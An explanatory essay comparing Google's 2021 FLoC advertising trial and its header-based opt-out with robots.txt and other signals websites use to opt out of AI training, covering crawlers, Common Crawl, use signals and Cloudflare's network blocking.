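# What Chrome's FLoC trial predicts about website opt-outs from AI training

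## How websites tell browsers and crawlers what not to do

Companies that build large AI models train them on enormous amounts of text, much of it copied from public websites by programs called crawlers. The companies usually do not ask a site's owner first. The owner can object by publishing an opt-out signal, a machine-readable statement that the owner does not want the site's pages used in a given way. This arrangement is default-on, meaning that a site or person is included unless they opt out.

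In 2021 Google tested Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC), an advertising system in which Chrome assigned each browser to a "cohort" of thousands with similar recent browsing history and showed advertisers the cohort's label. Visits to a website could count toward this assignment unless the site's server sent a one-line objection. FLoC is a natural comparison for AI training because in both cases sites were included by default and had to object in a form that a program could read.

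How well the FLoC record predicts the way AI opt-outs work depends in large part on how similar their technical mechanisms are. Websites opted out of FLoC through an HTTP header, while most AI opt-outs are in a file named robots.txt, and the two do different things.

### What a server sends along with a page

When someone clicks a link, the browser uses the Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) to send a short text request to the site's server, the computer that holds the page. The request names the page and adds a few lines about the sender, including a User-Agent line that identifies the program making the request. The server replies with a status code (200 for success, 404 for a page it cannot find) and a block of headers, neither of which the user sees, followed by the page itself.

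A header is a single line with a name, a colon and a value. `Content-Type: text/html`, for instance, marks what follows as a web page and not a picture. An administrator can set the server to attach a header to every page of a site at once, so one change in one place covers thousands of pages. Some headers switch browser features off, and the Permissions-Policy header is one of these. A site that wanted no part in FLoC sent this:

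```
Permissions-Policy: interest-cohort=()
```

"Interest-cohort" was Chrome's name for the feature, and the empty parentheses are an empty list of sites allowed to use it. The server has already sent the page by the time the browser reads the line, so a header of this kind can affect what the receiving program does next but not who receives the page.

A crawler is a program that fetches a page, then fetches the pages it links to, and so on. Search engines build their indexes this way. Crawlers send the same kind of request as browsers, so to the server a crawler's request looks much like a person's visit except for the User-Agent line, which the crawler's operator chooses. OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, sends a User-Agent string that resembles a browser's but includes "GPTBot" and a version number. OpenAI also publishes the IP addresses GPTBot uses, so a site can check whether a visitor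 using that name is genuine.

### robots.txt

A site that wants to address crawlers before they fetch anything uses robots.txt, a plain text file at the top level of the site. The practice began in 1994, as Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, recounts. A crawler that follows the convention fetches this file first and checks it before requesting other pages. Three lines are enough to keep GPTBot out of nearly all of a site:

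```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

The first line names the crawler. The slash in the second line matches every path on the site, and the third line makes an exception for the folder of press releases. When two rules match the same page, the one with the longer path applies, so the order of the lines does not matter. A crawler not named in the file follows the rules for `*`, which cover all other crawlers. If there are no such rules, it may fetch everything. A missing or empty robots.txt therefore allows every crawler, so this system is also default-on.

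Naming crawlers one by one worked tolerably well for search engines, because there are few of them and site owners mostly want them. *Considerations for AI Opt-Out* (2024), by the internet standards engineer Mark Nottingham, points out that this approach fits AI badly. A rule for GPTBot has no effect on Google, Mistral or a company that starts crawling next month, and an owner who misses one crawler cannot remove the pages from that company's model. A `Disallow` rule for `*` covers crawlers the owner hasn't named, but it also blocks the search engines that bring the site its visitors, unless the owner allows every search engine and other welcome bot by name.

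Robots.txt was in use for 28 years before the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a formal standard for it, *RFC 9309*, in September 2022. The IETF worded the rules as a request to crawlers and added that they "are not a form of access authorization". A login page or paywall controls access because the server withholds the page until the visitor logs in or pays. Robots.txt alone does not stop a server from sending a page to a crawler that ignores the file. Cloudflare, whose network many sites place between themselves and their visitors, says in its customer documentation, *robots.txt setting*, that compliance is voluntary and some operators may crawl the site regardless. An owner who wants to refuse a crawler outright has to configure the server, or a service such as Cloudflare's, to reject its requests.

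### How a page becomes training data

Some website text reaches AI models through a company's own crawler. OpenAI's GPTBot, for example, copies pages that OpenAI may use to train its models. Developers generally strip menus and code from such copies, discard duplicates and poor text, and train the model on what remains. The model learns by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text while the training software adjusts billions of numerical settings. The finished model contains no file for any given website, and nobody can remove one site's contribution.

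Engineers, publishers and AI companies discussed the timing of opt-outs at a September 2024 workshop held by the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that looks after the long-term design of the internet. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) describes a gap between when a page is crawled and when its content is used. A crawler can read a site's preferences when it visits, but they are generally gone by the time someone puts a question to the model. Preferences also change, while models take a long time to build and developers cannot easily revise them, so pages from the years before their owners had heard of language models stay available for training. Nottingham had made the related point in 2024 that a company can keep its old copies and reuse them in new models indefinitely. A robots.txt rule written today applies to new visits but not to copies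 a company already holds, unless the company chooses to apply it to them.

AI developers can also get web pages from an archive. Common Crawl, a non-profit, collects pages from a large part of the web with its crawler, CCBot, and publishes them for anyone to download. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) describes Common Crawl as the main source of web data for training AI models. Developers who use the archive don't need to visit the original sites. CCBot collects only pages it has permission to fetch, so a site can stay out of future archives by blocking CCBot in robots.txt, but blocking only GPTBot does not affect CCBot.

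Many site owners who block AI crawlers don't block CCBot, so AI companies can still get their pages from Common Crawl's public archive. In October 2026 Lawenda collected the signals of about 3.4 million reachable websites under the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German national domains. Among sites that used robots.txt to block AI crawlers by name, the share that also blocked CCBot ranged from 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland. Between 20% and 42%, depending on the country, named only one company's crawlers. The figures probably understate how many sites block CCBot, because Lawenda took the lists of sites from Common Crawl, and sites that block CCBot tend to be missing from them.

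### Rules about fetching and signals about use

The GPTBot example above is an access rule, which asks a crawler not to fetch a page. An owner who wants a page fetched for search, say, but kept out of training needs a use signal, which doesn't restrict fetching but asks that the page not be used for a stated purpose. Owners need this distinction because one crawl often supplies several products. Many search companies also train AI models. OpenAI has a separate search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, but may use a single crawl for both search and training when a site allows both OAI-SearchBot and GPTBot.

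Google-Extended is the best-known use signal, and it is confusing because it looks exactly like an access rule. An owner writes a group in robots.txt with `User-agent: Google-Extended` and `Disallow: /`, but no crawler of that name exists. Google fetches pages with its ordinary crawlers whatever this group contains, and the group only controls how Google uses the pages afterwards. According to *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026), a single rule covers both the training of Google's Gemini models and "grounding", in which Google supplies web pages to a finished model while it composes an answer, in the Gemini apps and on Vertex AI, its service for businesses. A site that opts out keeps its place in Google Search.

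Cloudflare took a different approach in 2025 with Content Signals. Its customers, or anyone else, can add a line to robots.txt that names the use directly:

```
Content-Signal: ai-train=no
```

A robots.txt line that states preferences by category of use is much easier to read, and the owner does not need to know what each company calls its control. The IETF's *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025), a working draft rather than a standard, sets out the categories, which cover search results as well as AI training. Because the line is new, it has no effect on a crawler until the crawler's operator decides to support it. As Sasson (2026) notes in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, Google's software for reading robots.txt drops lines it does not recognize.

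A newer design gets around that by adding a new name to robots.txt instead of a new kind of line. On October 30, 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each announced that they would read a shared signal for AI training, which Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, had specified in a draft for the IETF. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, Anthropic had already started building support. The site owner writes an ordinary robots.txt group and puts the name of a use, `__usage_ai-training`, where the crawler's name would go. Google-Extended works in a similar way, but here several companies have agreed on the name. Microsoft plans to start in February 2027, and the others are to follow on their own schedules. Eight days before the announcements, Southern (2026), in *Google's Illyes*, reported on a Google video with the message that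 robots.txt covers crawling and not what anyone does with the content. That is still a fair description of RFC 9309, so a use signal in the same file depends on a separate promise from each company.

OpenAI treats a `Disallow` rule for GPTBot as both a limit on crawling and a signal that the site's content should not be used for training at all. It makes no such promise in its documentation for ChatGPT-User, which opens a page when a person asks ChatGPT about it. OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules may not apply to those visits because a user initiates them.

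Site owners also have some way to check whether crawlers follow access rules, but no comparable way to check whether companies follow use signals. If GPTBot requests a page that robots.txt closes to it, the request appears in the server's log, which records every visit. This evidence is imperfect, since a crawler can use another name or a company can get the page from an archive. With use signals, a crawler whose operator complies still fetches the page, so the log looks the same whether the company later trains on the copy or discards it. At the 2024 workshop, the most common reason participants gave for their distrust was the lack of any way to monitor compliance.

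Sites can also send use signals outside robots.txt. *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2025) proposes a way for a server to send AI preferences along with a page, and Microsoft's plan lets a site set its training preference for a single page in an HTTP header. An AI opt-out sent this way would travel much as the FLoC opt-out did, but to a different kind of recipient. The FLoC header went to Chrome, whose maker was running the test, and the browser could act on it at once. An AI header goes to whichever company collects the page, and that company may decide whether to train on it months later, in a data center the site's owner knows nothing about.

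### One short trial and a larger record

The FLoC trial is a single case, run by one company in one browser for a few months. It can suggest how website owners behave when they are included by default and can opt out with a line of code. It cannot be used to estimate rates, such as the share of sites that will object, or to show what happens when an opt-out has existed for years and money depends on it.

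The record on AI opt-outs is much larger than the FLoC record, though it also has gaps. Researchers have collected robots.txt files from millions of sites, which show what sites declare and, with some investigation, who wrote the declarations. Liu, Luo and colleagues studied robots.txt on popular sites, "NoAI" tags and services that block crawlers outright. They also surveyed artists, many of whom publish on platforms whose settings they do not control. Other researchers have tested what crawlers do when a site asks them to stay away. The IETF's drafts and the workshop report show where engineers, publishers and AI companies disagreed. The law also matters, especially in the European Union, where rightholders can reserve works from commercial text and data mining and an opt-out signal can carry legal weight. Where the two records conflict, the evidence about AI should count for more, since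 it concerns the practice in question and covers far more sites and companies.

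## The FLoC trial of 2021

Google designed FLoC to replace the third-party cookie, a small identifier that an advertising company stores in a browser through code embedded on other people's websites. Because the company's code runs on thousands of sites, the cookie lets it recognize the browser on all of them and build a profile of the user. Other browsers had begun to block these cookies by default, and in January 2020 Google announced that Chrome would stop supporting them within two years. FLoC was part of the Privacy Sandbox, a set of Google proposals for continuing targeted advertising without third-party cookies. Vale (2021) announced on March 30, in *Privacy, sustainability and the importance of “and”*, that Google was starting to test FLoC on real users.

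The test was an origin trial, a time-limited release of a new browser feature to some websites and users. A site owner or advertising company registered with Google for a token and placed it in a page, and the feature then worked on that page for browsers in the trial. Reading cohort labels required registration, but most of the pages Chrome used to compute them belonged to people who had never registered.

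### From a week of browsing to a label

The Chromium Projects' *FLoC Origin Trial & Clustering* describes how Chrome calculated a browser's cohort. Chrome used only the domain names of the websites the browser had visited over the previous seven days. It counted a visit to a soup recipe on recipes.example as "recipes.example" and ignored the text of the page. A browser with fewer than seven countable domains got no cohort.

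For each domain, Chrome generated 50 random numbers from a bell curve. The random generator took its starting point from the domain's name, so every copy of Chrome produced the same 50 numbers for the same domain. Chrome then added up the numbers for all the domains, position by position, and kept only the sign of each total:

```
total(i) = x(domain 1, i) + x(domain 2, i) + ... + x(domain n, i)
bit(i)   = sign of total(i), for i = 1 to 50
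```

The sums for people who visit the same sites include many of the same numbers, so their signs tend to agree. If one person visits a domains, another visits b, and they share s of them, any one bit matches with probability 1 − arccos(s/√(ab))/π. Two people with ten domains each and eight in common match on any one bit about 80% of the time, and on all of the first 13 bits about 5% of the time. Two people with no domains in common match on all 13 about one time in 8,192.

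A Google server then grouped the bit patterns into cohorts. It counted how many "qualifying users" had each pattern, meaning people whose browsing history Google already received through Chrome's sync feature. The server divided the patterns by their first bit, then divided each half by the second bit, and continued as long as both parts of a division held at least 2,000 qualifying users. This produced 33,872 cohorts, each defined by the first 13 to 20 bits. Google sent the list to Chrome browsers, and each browser used it to find its own cohort on the user's device. Google had set the boundaries between cohorts, however, using data on its own servers. *Privacy Limitations Of Interest-based Advertising On The Web* (Berke and Calacci, 2022) points out that FLoC used no federated learning, despite its name.

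Google withheld 792 of the cohorts, about 2.3%, because their members visited pages on a sensitive subject, such as medicine or religion, at a rate more than ten percentage points above the general population's.

A script on a page could ask for the label by calling `document.interestCohort()`. According to Google, the reply looked like this:

```
{ "id": "14159", "version": "chrome.2.1" }
```

The id was the cohort's number. The version identified the grouping method, since Google expected to try several. To learn whether a cohort liked gardening or football, an advertiser had to record what browsers with the same number did. The call failed without explanation if the user was in a private window, had just cleared the browsing history or belonged to a withheld cohort.

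### Which pages counted

During the trial, Chrome included a domain in FLoC if a page there called `document.interestCohort()` or loaded material that Chrome's ad-detection system recognized as advertising. Other sites were excluded by default. The default for AI training is broader, because a site without a robots.txt file is open to crawlers whether it is an ad-free personal page or a newspaper. FLoC still included many sites. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that campaigned against FLoC, noted that most websites carry ads and objected that Google had not asked their owners to opt in (EFF, 2021).

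A site with ads could opt out by sending the header `Permissions-Policy: interest-cohort=()`. Chrome then excluded the visit from its cohort calculation and withheld the cohort label from every script on the page, including those of the owner's advertising partners. The header applied only to the pages that sent it, and one qualifying page was enough to include the whole domain. If an owner set the header on a blog but forgot the shop on the same domain, the domain could still count toward visitors' cohorts.

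The header excluded the site from the cohort calculation but did not remove its visitors from FLoC. If one of a person's ten countable domains opted out, the formula above gives at least a three-in-four chance that the person's cohort would change, but FLoC would still assign them one. Only the user or the browser maker could prevent FLoC from assigning a cohort at all.

On March 3, 2021, before the trial began, Google explained the default in *Intent to Experiment* (Xiao, 2021), a notice to Chrome developers. The long-term aim was for FLoC to be "fully opt-in at the page level", so that only pages using the new function would count. But few pages would use it in a small trial, and Chrome would need more sites for the cohorts to be useful. For the trial only, Chrome would also count pages that seemed likely to use FLoC in future, using ads as the sign. Google conceded in its guide for developers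 that this assumption was "unlikely to be completely realistic" but called it the most plausible one available.

Brave, which makes a rival browser from Chrome's open-source code, suspected a different motive. In a passage quoted by the technology news site Thurrott, it suggested that Google had made FLoC opt-out because an opt-in system that harmed privacy would never reach the scale advertisers need. Both explanations assume that too few sites would have joined by choice, at least at first, but they differ on whether Google meant the default to last. Chrome's code supports Google's account on that point. The rule that counted pages with ads was off by default, and developers had to turn it on with a separate switch to reproduce the trial.

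Even with "opt-in at the page level," a publisher could have joined the trial without deciding to, because a page used FLoC if any script on it made the call. The scripts with a use for cohort labels came mainly from advertising companies.

### The user's way out

At launch, Chrome users could leave the trial only by blocking third-party cookies, which also broke some logins. Google had announced in January 2021 that a simple on/off control for the Privacy Sandbox would arrive with Chrome 90 in April (Chromium Blog, 2021), and Vale repeated the April date when the trial opened.

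By May 2021, according to How-To Geek (2021), Chrome's ordinary settings included a "Privacy Sandbox" switch, on by default, and turning it off kept the browser out of the FLoC trial. Google's *M91 Enterprise Release Notes* (2021), dated May 25, mention surveying people who visited that settings page, so the page was already in place. The switch covered the whole Privacy Sandbox, and its label didn't mention FLoC.

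A control for FLoC itself took longer. gHacks' *Here is how you disable FLoC in Google Chrome* (2021) described one on May 31, but it was available only in Canary, the experimental version of Chrome that Google updates daily, and only to people who first changed a hidden setting. WP Tavern's *Chrome Canary Adds Flag for Disabling FLoC Testing* explained that these users could reset their cohort or leave FLoC altogether. Google's *M92 Enterprise Release Notes* (2021), dated July 20, a week after the trial ended, listed the FLoC controls as new in Chrome 92.

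Ordinary users had a general switch within about two months of the trial's launch, but they got a switch specific to FLoC only after the trial had ended. The delay did less harm than EFF feared in 2021, because Google never brought the trial to the version of Chrome that most people use.

### How many browsers took part

Vale named ten countries for the trial: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Australia and New Zealand. None is in Europe, where Google faced stricter privacy law. Google chose browsers at random within these countries. Published estimates of how many it chose vary widely.

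Chrome's rules normally limit an origin trial to 0.5% of all Chrome page loads. In the discussion under the March notice, Xiao asked for 5%, because advertising companies could not train a sound model on 0.5%. Josh Karlin, another Chrome engineer, reported on April 2 that the function worked for half of the users of Chrome's three test versions (Canary, Dev and Beta) on sites with a token. It was due to reach 0.5% of users on Stable, the regular version, early the following week. On April 19 Karlin confirmed that nothing had changed. When a developer asked in September how widely the function had been rolled out, Karlin replied that it had reached 0.5% at most and had run on "canary/dev/beta channels, but not stable".

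EFF's figure of "millions" of browsers, from the day of the launch, assumed a rollout to Stable that never happened. EFF had heard that the trial covered 0.5% of Chrome users in some regions, which would be millions of users. Berke and Calacci repeated the word "millions" a year later. The test versions may have had millions of users between them, but Google gave no number, and a developer who asked Karlin how many people used each version got no answer in the thread.

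AdMonsters' *What We Learned From the FLoC Origin Trial*, written for the online advertising trade, reported that the trial covered about 0.2% of Chrome users and ran only in certain versions, such as Canary. AdMonsters did not explain where the 0.2% came from, but it fits Karlin's account better than EFF's estimate does. Karlin's account is the most reliable on which browsers took part, because Karlin was an engineer running the trial and gave the account after it ended.

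Many more people supplied data for FLoC than ever had a cohort label that websites could read. Google's documentation gives 33,872 cohorts with at least 2,000 qualifying users in each, so Google used the synced browsing of at least 67.7 million people to draw the cohort boundaries. These people were not necessarily in the trial, and websites could not read a label from most of their browsers. The total does not make EFF's estimate correct, but it does make "a small test" an incomplete description.

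Some large sites and publishing tools blocked FLoC during the trial, when very few of their visitors had a cohort. Hardly any of the owners could have seen an effect on their own sites, so they were reacting to Google's announcement and the campaign against it. This affects how well their behavior predicts reactions to AI training, because they were responding to news about a system that might come.

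### Other browsers say no

Google proposed FLoC as a web standard, which needed other browser makers to adopt it, but they didn't. 9to5Google's *Brave and Vivaldi browsers won't adopt FLoC, calling Google's initiative ‘privacy-invasive’* (2021) reported the first refusals on April 14. Brave and Vivaldi both use Chromium, the open-source code that Chrome is also built on, so their makers had to remove or disable FLoC, which would otherwise have come with the code. Snyder and Eich wrote in *Why Brave Disables FLoC* that Brave opposed any feature that shares information about users without their fully informed consent. Brave had never enabled the parts of FLoC that affected privacy in its public releases.

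Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, said it had "no current plans" to adopt FLoC, as SiliconANGLE's *Browser makers hesitant about FLoC, Google's ad cookie replacement* (2021) reported two days later. Microsoft and Opera gave similar answers. Safari did not adopt FLoC either, but Apple's position is less certain. 9to5Google listed Safari among the browsers without immediate plans, while AppleInsider's *Browsers push back against Google's proposed FLoC ad system* cited only a tweet in which John Wilander, an engineer on Safari's tracking protection, relayed Brave's criticism.

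Most of these browsers had small shares of web users. Digiday put Safari at around 20% worldwide and Firefox below 4%, and Brave's share was smaller still. But each refusal kept all of a browser's users out of FLoC, including people who had never heard of it, without requiring the sites they visited to send a header. FLoC could run only where the browser maker cooperated, and only Chrome adopted it.

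### The end of the trial

Google had set the trial to end on July 13, 2021. On July 2, Karlin told developers that Google would not extend it and was working on improvements before any further testing. Google declined to publish participants' feedback. WP Tavern's *Google Concludes FLoC Origin Trial* (2021) quoted Michael Kleber, a FLoC designer, telling a standards group that "the main summary of that feedback will be the next version". In August, Google's *Progress in the Privacy Sandbox* (2021) still described a coming second version of FLoC. In September, Google postponed the next tests by three months, and in January 2022 it replaced FLoC with a different proposal called Topics.

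In its documentation for Topics, Google later gave its reasons for dropping FLoC. Companies could use cohort labels for fingerprinting, which means combining small details about a browser to single it out. The labels could also link a person to a sensitive category, and users found the system hard to understand. The fingerprinting worry was well founded, because one of 33,872 labels carries about 15 bits of information, enough to narrow a crowd of 34 million to about a thousand people. A browser's label could also change every week, so a series of labels could narrow the crowd further. Berke and Calacci rebuilt the algorithm and applied it to the 2017 browsing records of more than 90,000 American devices. The sequence of labels was unique for more than half of the devices after three weeks and for more than 95% after four. They also tested whether cohorts revealed a household's race, and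 found that they did not. Because their sample was far smaller than Google's, they had to form their own cohorts instead of reusing the ones from the trial, so the percentages are best read as a sign of how quickly the protection weakened.

None of the reasons Google listed concerned website owners. Google changed the rule about sites, but it had described the opt-in aim before the trial began, so the change should not be credited to the sites that sent the header. AdMonsters reported in 2021, after a Google presentation at an IETF meeting, that future tests would not include sites automatically, and linked this to the bad publicity. The protests may have held Google to its plan, but the public record does not show whether Google would otherwise have kept including sites by default.

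### The default changes in Topics

Under Topics, Chrome sorted websites into about 300 subjects, such as "Fitness" or "Travel", based on their domain names. Each week it picked the subjects that came up most in a user's browsing and kept them for three weeks. A participating site could receive up to three of them, one for each week. Search Engine Land's *Google kills FLoC, introduces Topics API as its next-gen targeting tech* quotes Ben Galbraith, a product director for Chrome, as saying that a site that did not take part "doesn't provide a topic nor does it receive a topic". A site whose owner did nothing was now left out, as long as nobody else called the Topics function there.

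Galbraith added that a site's advertising partners could also opt in, confirming that Topics had the same weakness as the 2021 plan for FLoC. A publisher that ran an ad company's script might be counted because that company had chosen to use Topics. The publisher would then have to opt out, which Google's documentation allowed. The new rule protected sites without advertising partners, but the trial's ad-detection rule had mostly not counted those sites anyway. For the sites that FLoC had counted because they carried ads, much now depended on what their ad companies did.

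Google made Topics available to most Chrome users in 2023, with settings that let people remove individual subjects or turn the feature off. Topics was meant to replace third-party cookies, but in mid-2024 Google abandoned its plan to remove them from Chrome and left the choice to users, so advertisers could keep using the older, more precise method. In *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, Chavez (2025) announced on October 17, 2025 that Google would retire Topics and most of the Privacy Sandbox, citing low adoption and companies' feedback on the technologies' expected value.

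In *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox*, Grib, Verna and colleagues (2026) measured how low adoption was by crawling the 10,000 most popular websites every week for six months and recording which pages called each function. A handful of companies made most of the calls, and their activity was already falling before Google's announcement. Chrome marked Topics as deprecated in version 144 in January 2026, and Google scheduled its removal for version 150 in July.

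Topics offers mixed evidence on whether an opt-in system can reach the scale advertisers need, though Brave might take its fate as proof that one cannot. Earlier studies that Grib and colleagues review found Topics on roughly 30% to 40% of websites during its test phase, although much of that use looked experimental. Participation, whether chosen by the website or by an ad company, was therefore not negligible. Google never tested whether it would have lasted after the removal of third-party cookies, which Google was planning when it built FLoC.

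## Why a browser can enforce an opt-out and a crawler cannot

Chrome both ran FLoC and read websites' objections to it, whereas a website that objects to AI training puts its objection in a file for an unknown number of programs on other people's computers to read. Following a made-up site through both systems shows why this difference matters.

### example.com opts out twice

Suppose example.com publishes recipes and carries ads, and its owner wants no part in either system.

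A site owner opted out of FLoC by setting the server to send the `interest-cohort=()` header with every page. When a visitor whose browser was in the trial opened a page, Chrome received the header before any script on the page ran. Chrome then left the visit out when it next calculated the visitor's cohort, and it rejected calls to the cohort function from scripts on the page, such as an advertising company's. According to Google, it also rejected calls from frames, the separate small pages inside a page that often hold the ads. While FLoC was new, the security researcher Scott Helme pointed out that browsers can send a site a report when something on an opted-out page tries to read the cohort.

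For AI training, the same owner writes a robots.txt file that closes the site to GPTBot and the few other crawlers the owner has heard of. GPTBot obeys the file because OpenAI programmed it to. A crawler that isn't listed copies the whole site, which the file allows, and another crawler never reads the file. The owner forgot to list CCBot, so it adds the recipes to Common Crawl's archive, and a company the owner has never dealt with downloads them from there. When someone asks ChatGPT for a soup recipe, ChatGPT-User may open the page regardless of what the file contains. In each case a company decided whether to take the page, and example.com's server sent it to every program that requested it.

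Real sites also often leave it to the bot to decide whether to obey robots.txt. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that 62% of the sites whose robots.txt disallowed an on-demand fetcher such as ChatGPT-User still served it their pages.

When Chrome read the header, it left the visit out of the cohort and rejected the advertising company's call. The first was self-restraint, since Google was following a rule it had written into its own software. The second was enforcement against another company, which was possible because that company's script ran inside Chrome and could get the label only through Chrome. Robots.txt depends entirely on the operator's self-restraint, because a crawler runs on its operator's machines, with nobody else there to stop it.

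### One reader or thirty

Only Chrome implemented FLoC, so a site could opt out with one line and had to watch only one company. Cloudflare's *From Googlebot to GPTBot* (2025) tracked more than 30 AI and search crawlers and found that their ranking changed quickly. In May 2024, the five busiest AI-only crawlers belonged to ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Anthropic, Amazon, OpenAI and Apple. By May 2025, ByteDance's share of requests from AI-only crawlers had fallen from 42% to 7%, while Meta's crawler had risen from outside the top five to third, with 19%. A site owner who blocked the original five and never updated the file would not have blocked Meta's crawler.

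Companies have a reason to obey robots.txt even without enforcement. When a crawler ignores the file, site owners have reason to block crawlers by force, which hurts well-behaved companies along with the offender. This reason is strong for a large company that publishes its crawler's name and addresses, but weak for a little-known one, which has little reputation to lose and may be trying to catch up. Lee and Becker argued in *Your site, your rules*, Cloudflare's July 2026 announcement of new crawler controls, that search companies using one crawler for both search and training have an advantage that pushes newcomers toward evasion.

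Rival browser makers could refuse FLoC for all their users at once, but a crawler needs only a server that answers its requests. Each site owner can refuse only for their own site, so no one can refuse for the web as a whole. Any single refusal also matters little to AI developers. Nottingham and Krishnan recorded that at the 2024 workshop on AI opt-outs, at least one AI vendor was fairly relaxed about the spread of opt-outs because "there are plenty of tokens available" for training (tokens are the fragments of text that a model learns from).

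### What a late objection can still reach

Suppose the owner of example.com hears of both systems a month late. Chrome recalculated each visitor's cohort every seven days from the previous seven days of browsing. The first calculation after the owner added the header could still include earlier visits to the site, but the next could not. Within two weeks, no visitor's current cohort would reflect example.com, and the owner would not have to ask anyone to delete data. When a visitor cleared their browsing history, Chrome also calculated a new cohort without it.

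An advertising company could have saved the old cohort labels, and no header could have deleted them. WICG's *Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC)*, the design document for the system, acknowledged that a site that knew a visitor's email address could record that person's cohort and reveal it.

A trained model is not recalculated every week as a FLoC cohort was, and its developer cannot make it ignore one site's pages for particular tasks. Participants at the 2024 workshop considered an author who allows training but not military uses. The developer can either leave that author's pages out of a general-purpose model or train a separate model for each combination of conditions, and neither option appeals to developers.

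Nottingham suggested a rule that companies apply each page's current preference whenever they build a new model, no matter when they copied the page. This would bring AI training closer to FLoC, because each new model would work a little like a new cohort calculation, though months or years apart instead of a week. Existing models would need a transition period, and every company would have to check its old copies against the current files. The rule is technically possible, but companies would have to agree to it or a law would have to require it.

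*Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) tested late objections on the researchers' own websites. After chatbots had begun to return content from the sites, the researchers took some offline and gave others a robots.txt file that disallowed every crawler. Many chatbots kept returning the content, and only Duck.ai stopped in both cases. The researchers thought the companies had probably indexed the pages beforehand, so the result concerns stored copies more than what models had learned in training. A company can delete a stored copy far more easily than it can change a trained model, yet most of the chatbots still did not respond to the objection.

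### Texts travel and visits do not

FLoC recorded visits to a domain. If another food site copied example.com's soup recipe, a visit to the copy counted only for the other site. AI training uses the text itself, so a copy of the recipe is as useful as the original. Robots.txt is a separate file on the original site, so it is not copied with the page. The other site would have to add the owner's objection to its own robots.txt, which it has no particular reason to do.

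The 2024 workshop discussed two remedies. The first is for owners to embed the preference in the content, as photographers do with image files. But websites routinely strip such data to make files smaller, and plain text has nowhere to put it. The second is a central register that would hold a digital fingerprint of each work, so a developer could recognize a copy anywhere. Registers work for commercial music, but several participants doubted they could cover the whole internet.

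The two opt-outs also protect different people. How-To Geek's *What Is Google FLoC and How Does It Affect Privacy* described sites that sent the header as "effectively protecting their users". Site owners gained little from sending it except goodwill, and visitors who disliked FLoC could change browsers. An AI opt-out protects the owner's own work, so owners have a stronger motive to act, but readers can do almost nothing on their behalf.

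### Chrome was not neutral

Chrome may seem an odd enforcer because its maker, Google, also sold advertising. According to the Chromium Projects, the method for grouping browsers came from work by Google Research and Google Ads, whose experiments had found it rather good at reaching audiences such as "Cooking Enthusiasts". The header also didn't stop Chrome from syncing a user's history, including visits to example.com, to Google's servers if the user had turned syncing on.

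The objection is correct, and it weakens the contrast between the two systems. Site owners relied on Google's word for the calculation itself, much as they now rely on OpenAI's. But they could check Google's word more easily, because Google published the code for Chrome's FLoC features and anyone could run the browser and see what it did. Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect its training data in this way. Google also gave up very little by honoring the header in a small test, whereas an AI company that honors an opt-out loses training data. The header worked because one identifiable company ran the system in software that outsiders could examine, not because Google was neutral.

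OpenAI has since put itself in a position similar to Google's. Its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, lets ChatGPT see the pages a person visits, so a site's text can reach OpenAI without a crawler requesting it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* says the company does not train on browsed pages unless the user agrees, and even then leaves out pages that opt out of GPTBot. OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers FAQ* repeats the commitment. As with Chrome, the browser's maker reads a site's signal and acts on it, but the site has less evidence that its opt-out was honored. Its log would show what looks like an ordinary visit by a person, and the decision about training happens later on OpenAI's servers. The commitment also covers only OpenAI's browser.

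### Blocking at the network

The nearest substitute for an independent browser is a content delivery network, a company that stores copies of its customers' pages on servers around the world and answers visitors for them. Requests reach the network before the site, so the network can refuse a crawler before sending any text. Site owners can also refuse crawlers on their own servers. According to *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, 32% of the roughly 4,750 sites measured refused at least one of eight AI visitors, usually with the status code 403 ("forbidden"). About half of those sites refused all eight.

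A network covers many sites at once and keeps the list of crawlers current for them. Lee and Becker report that more than 20% of web domains are behind Cloudflare, which sorts bots by whether they collect pages for search, for training or for a person waiting for an answer. When a new training crawler appears, Cloudflare adds it to the list, and the owner of example.com doesn't need to know about it.

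Cloudflare can also bargain in a way that no single site can. Lee and Becker announced on July 1, 2026 that the crawlers Google, Apple and Microsoft use for both search and training would count as training crawlers from September 15. Any customer who blocked training would then have blocked Googlebot too, and might have disappeared from Google's search results. Cloudflare softened this plan before the date arrived. On August 21 Lee (2026), in *Say it once*, set out four conditions under which such a crawler could keep its access to sites that refuse training. Its operator must:

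- respect a no-training preference in robots.txt;
- let sites opt out of AI summaries;
- show each owner which pages it made available for training, along with figures on search;
- show publicly that refusing training does not hurt a site's ordinary search results.

The new setting, "Disallow AI Training", arrived on September 15. Rijo's *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (2026) explains that it blocks the training-only crawlers of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI at the network. Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot still get through, and Cloudflare writes a no-training rule into the site's robots.txt for their operators to follow. A stricter setting blocks all three, from search as well as training. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) described this arrangement as a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft, and labeled their crawlers "Accountable".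 Less than four weeks earlier, in August, PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026) had noted that no major operator offered page-by-page reporting on training, so it is unclear how much the label reflects working tools and how much it reflects commitments.

Cloudflare, the strongest gatekeeper on the AI side, fell back on asking the largest search companies to respect opt-outs. It could have blocked Googlebot, but its customers need Google's traffic. Rival browser makers could easily leave out FLoC because their users lost nothing without it.

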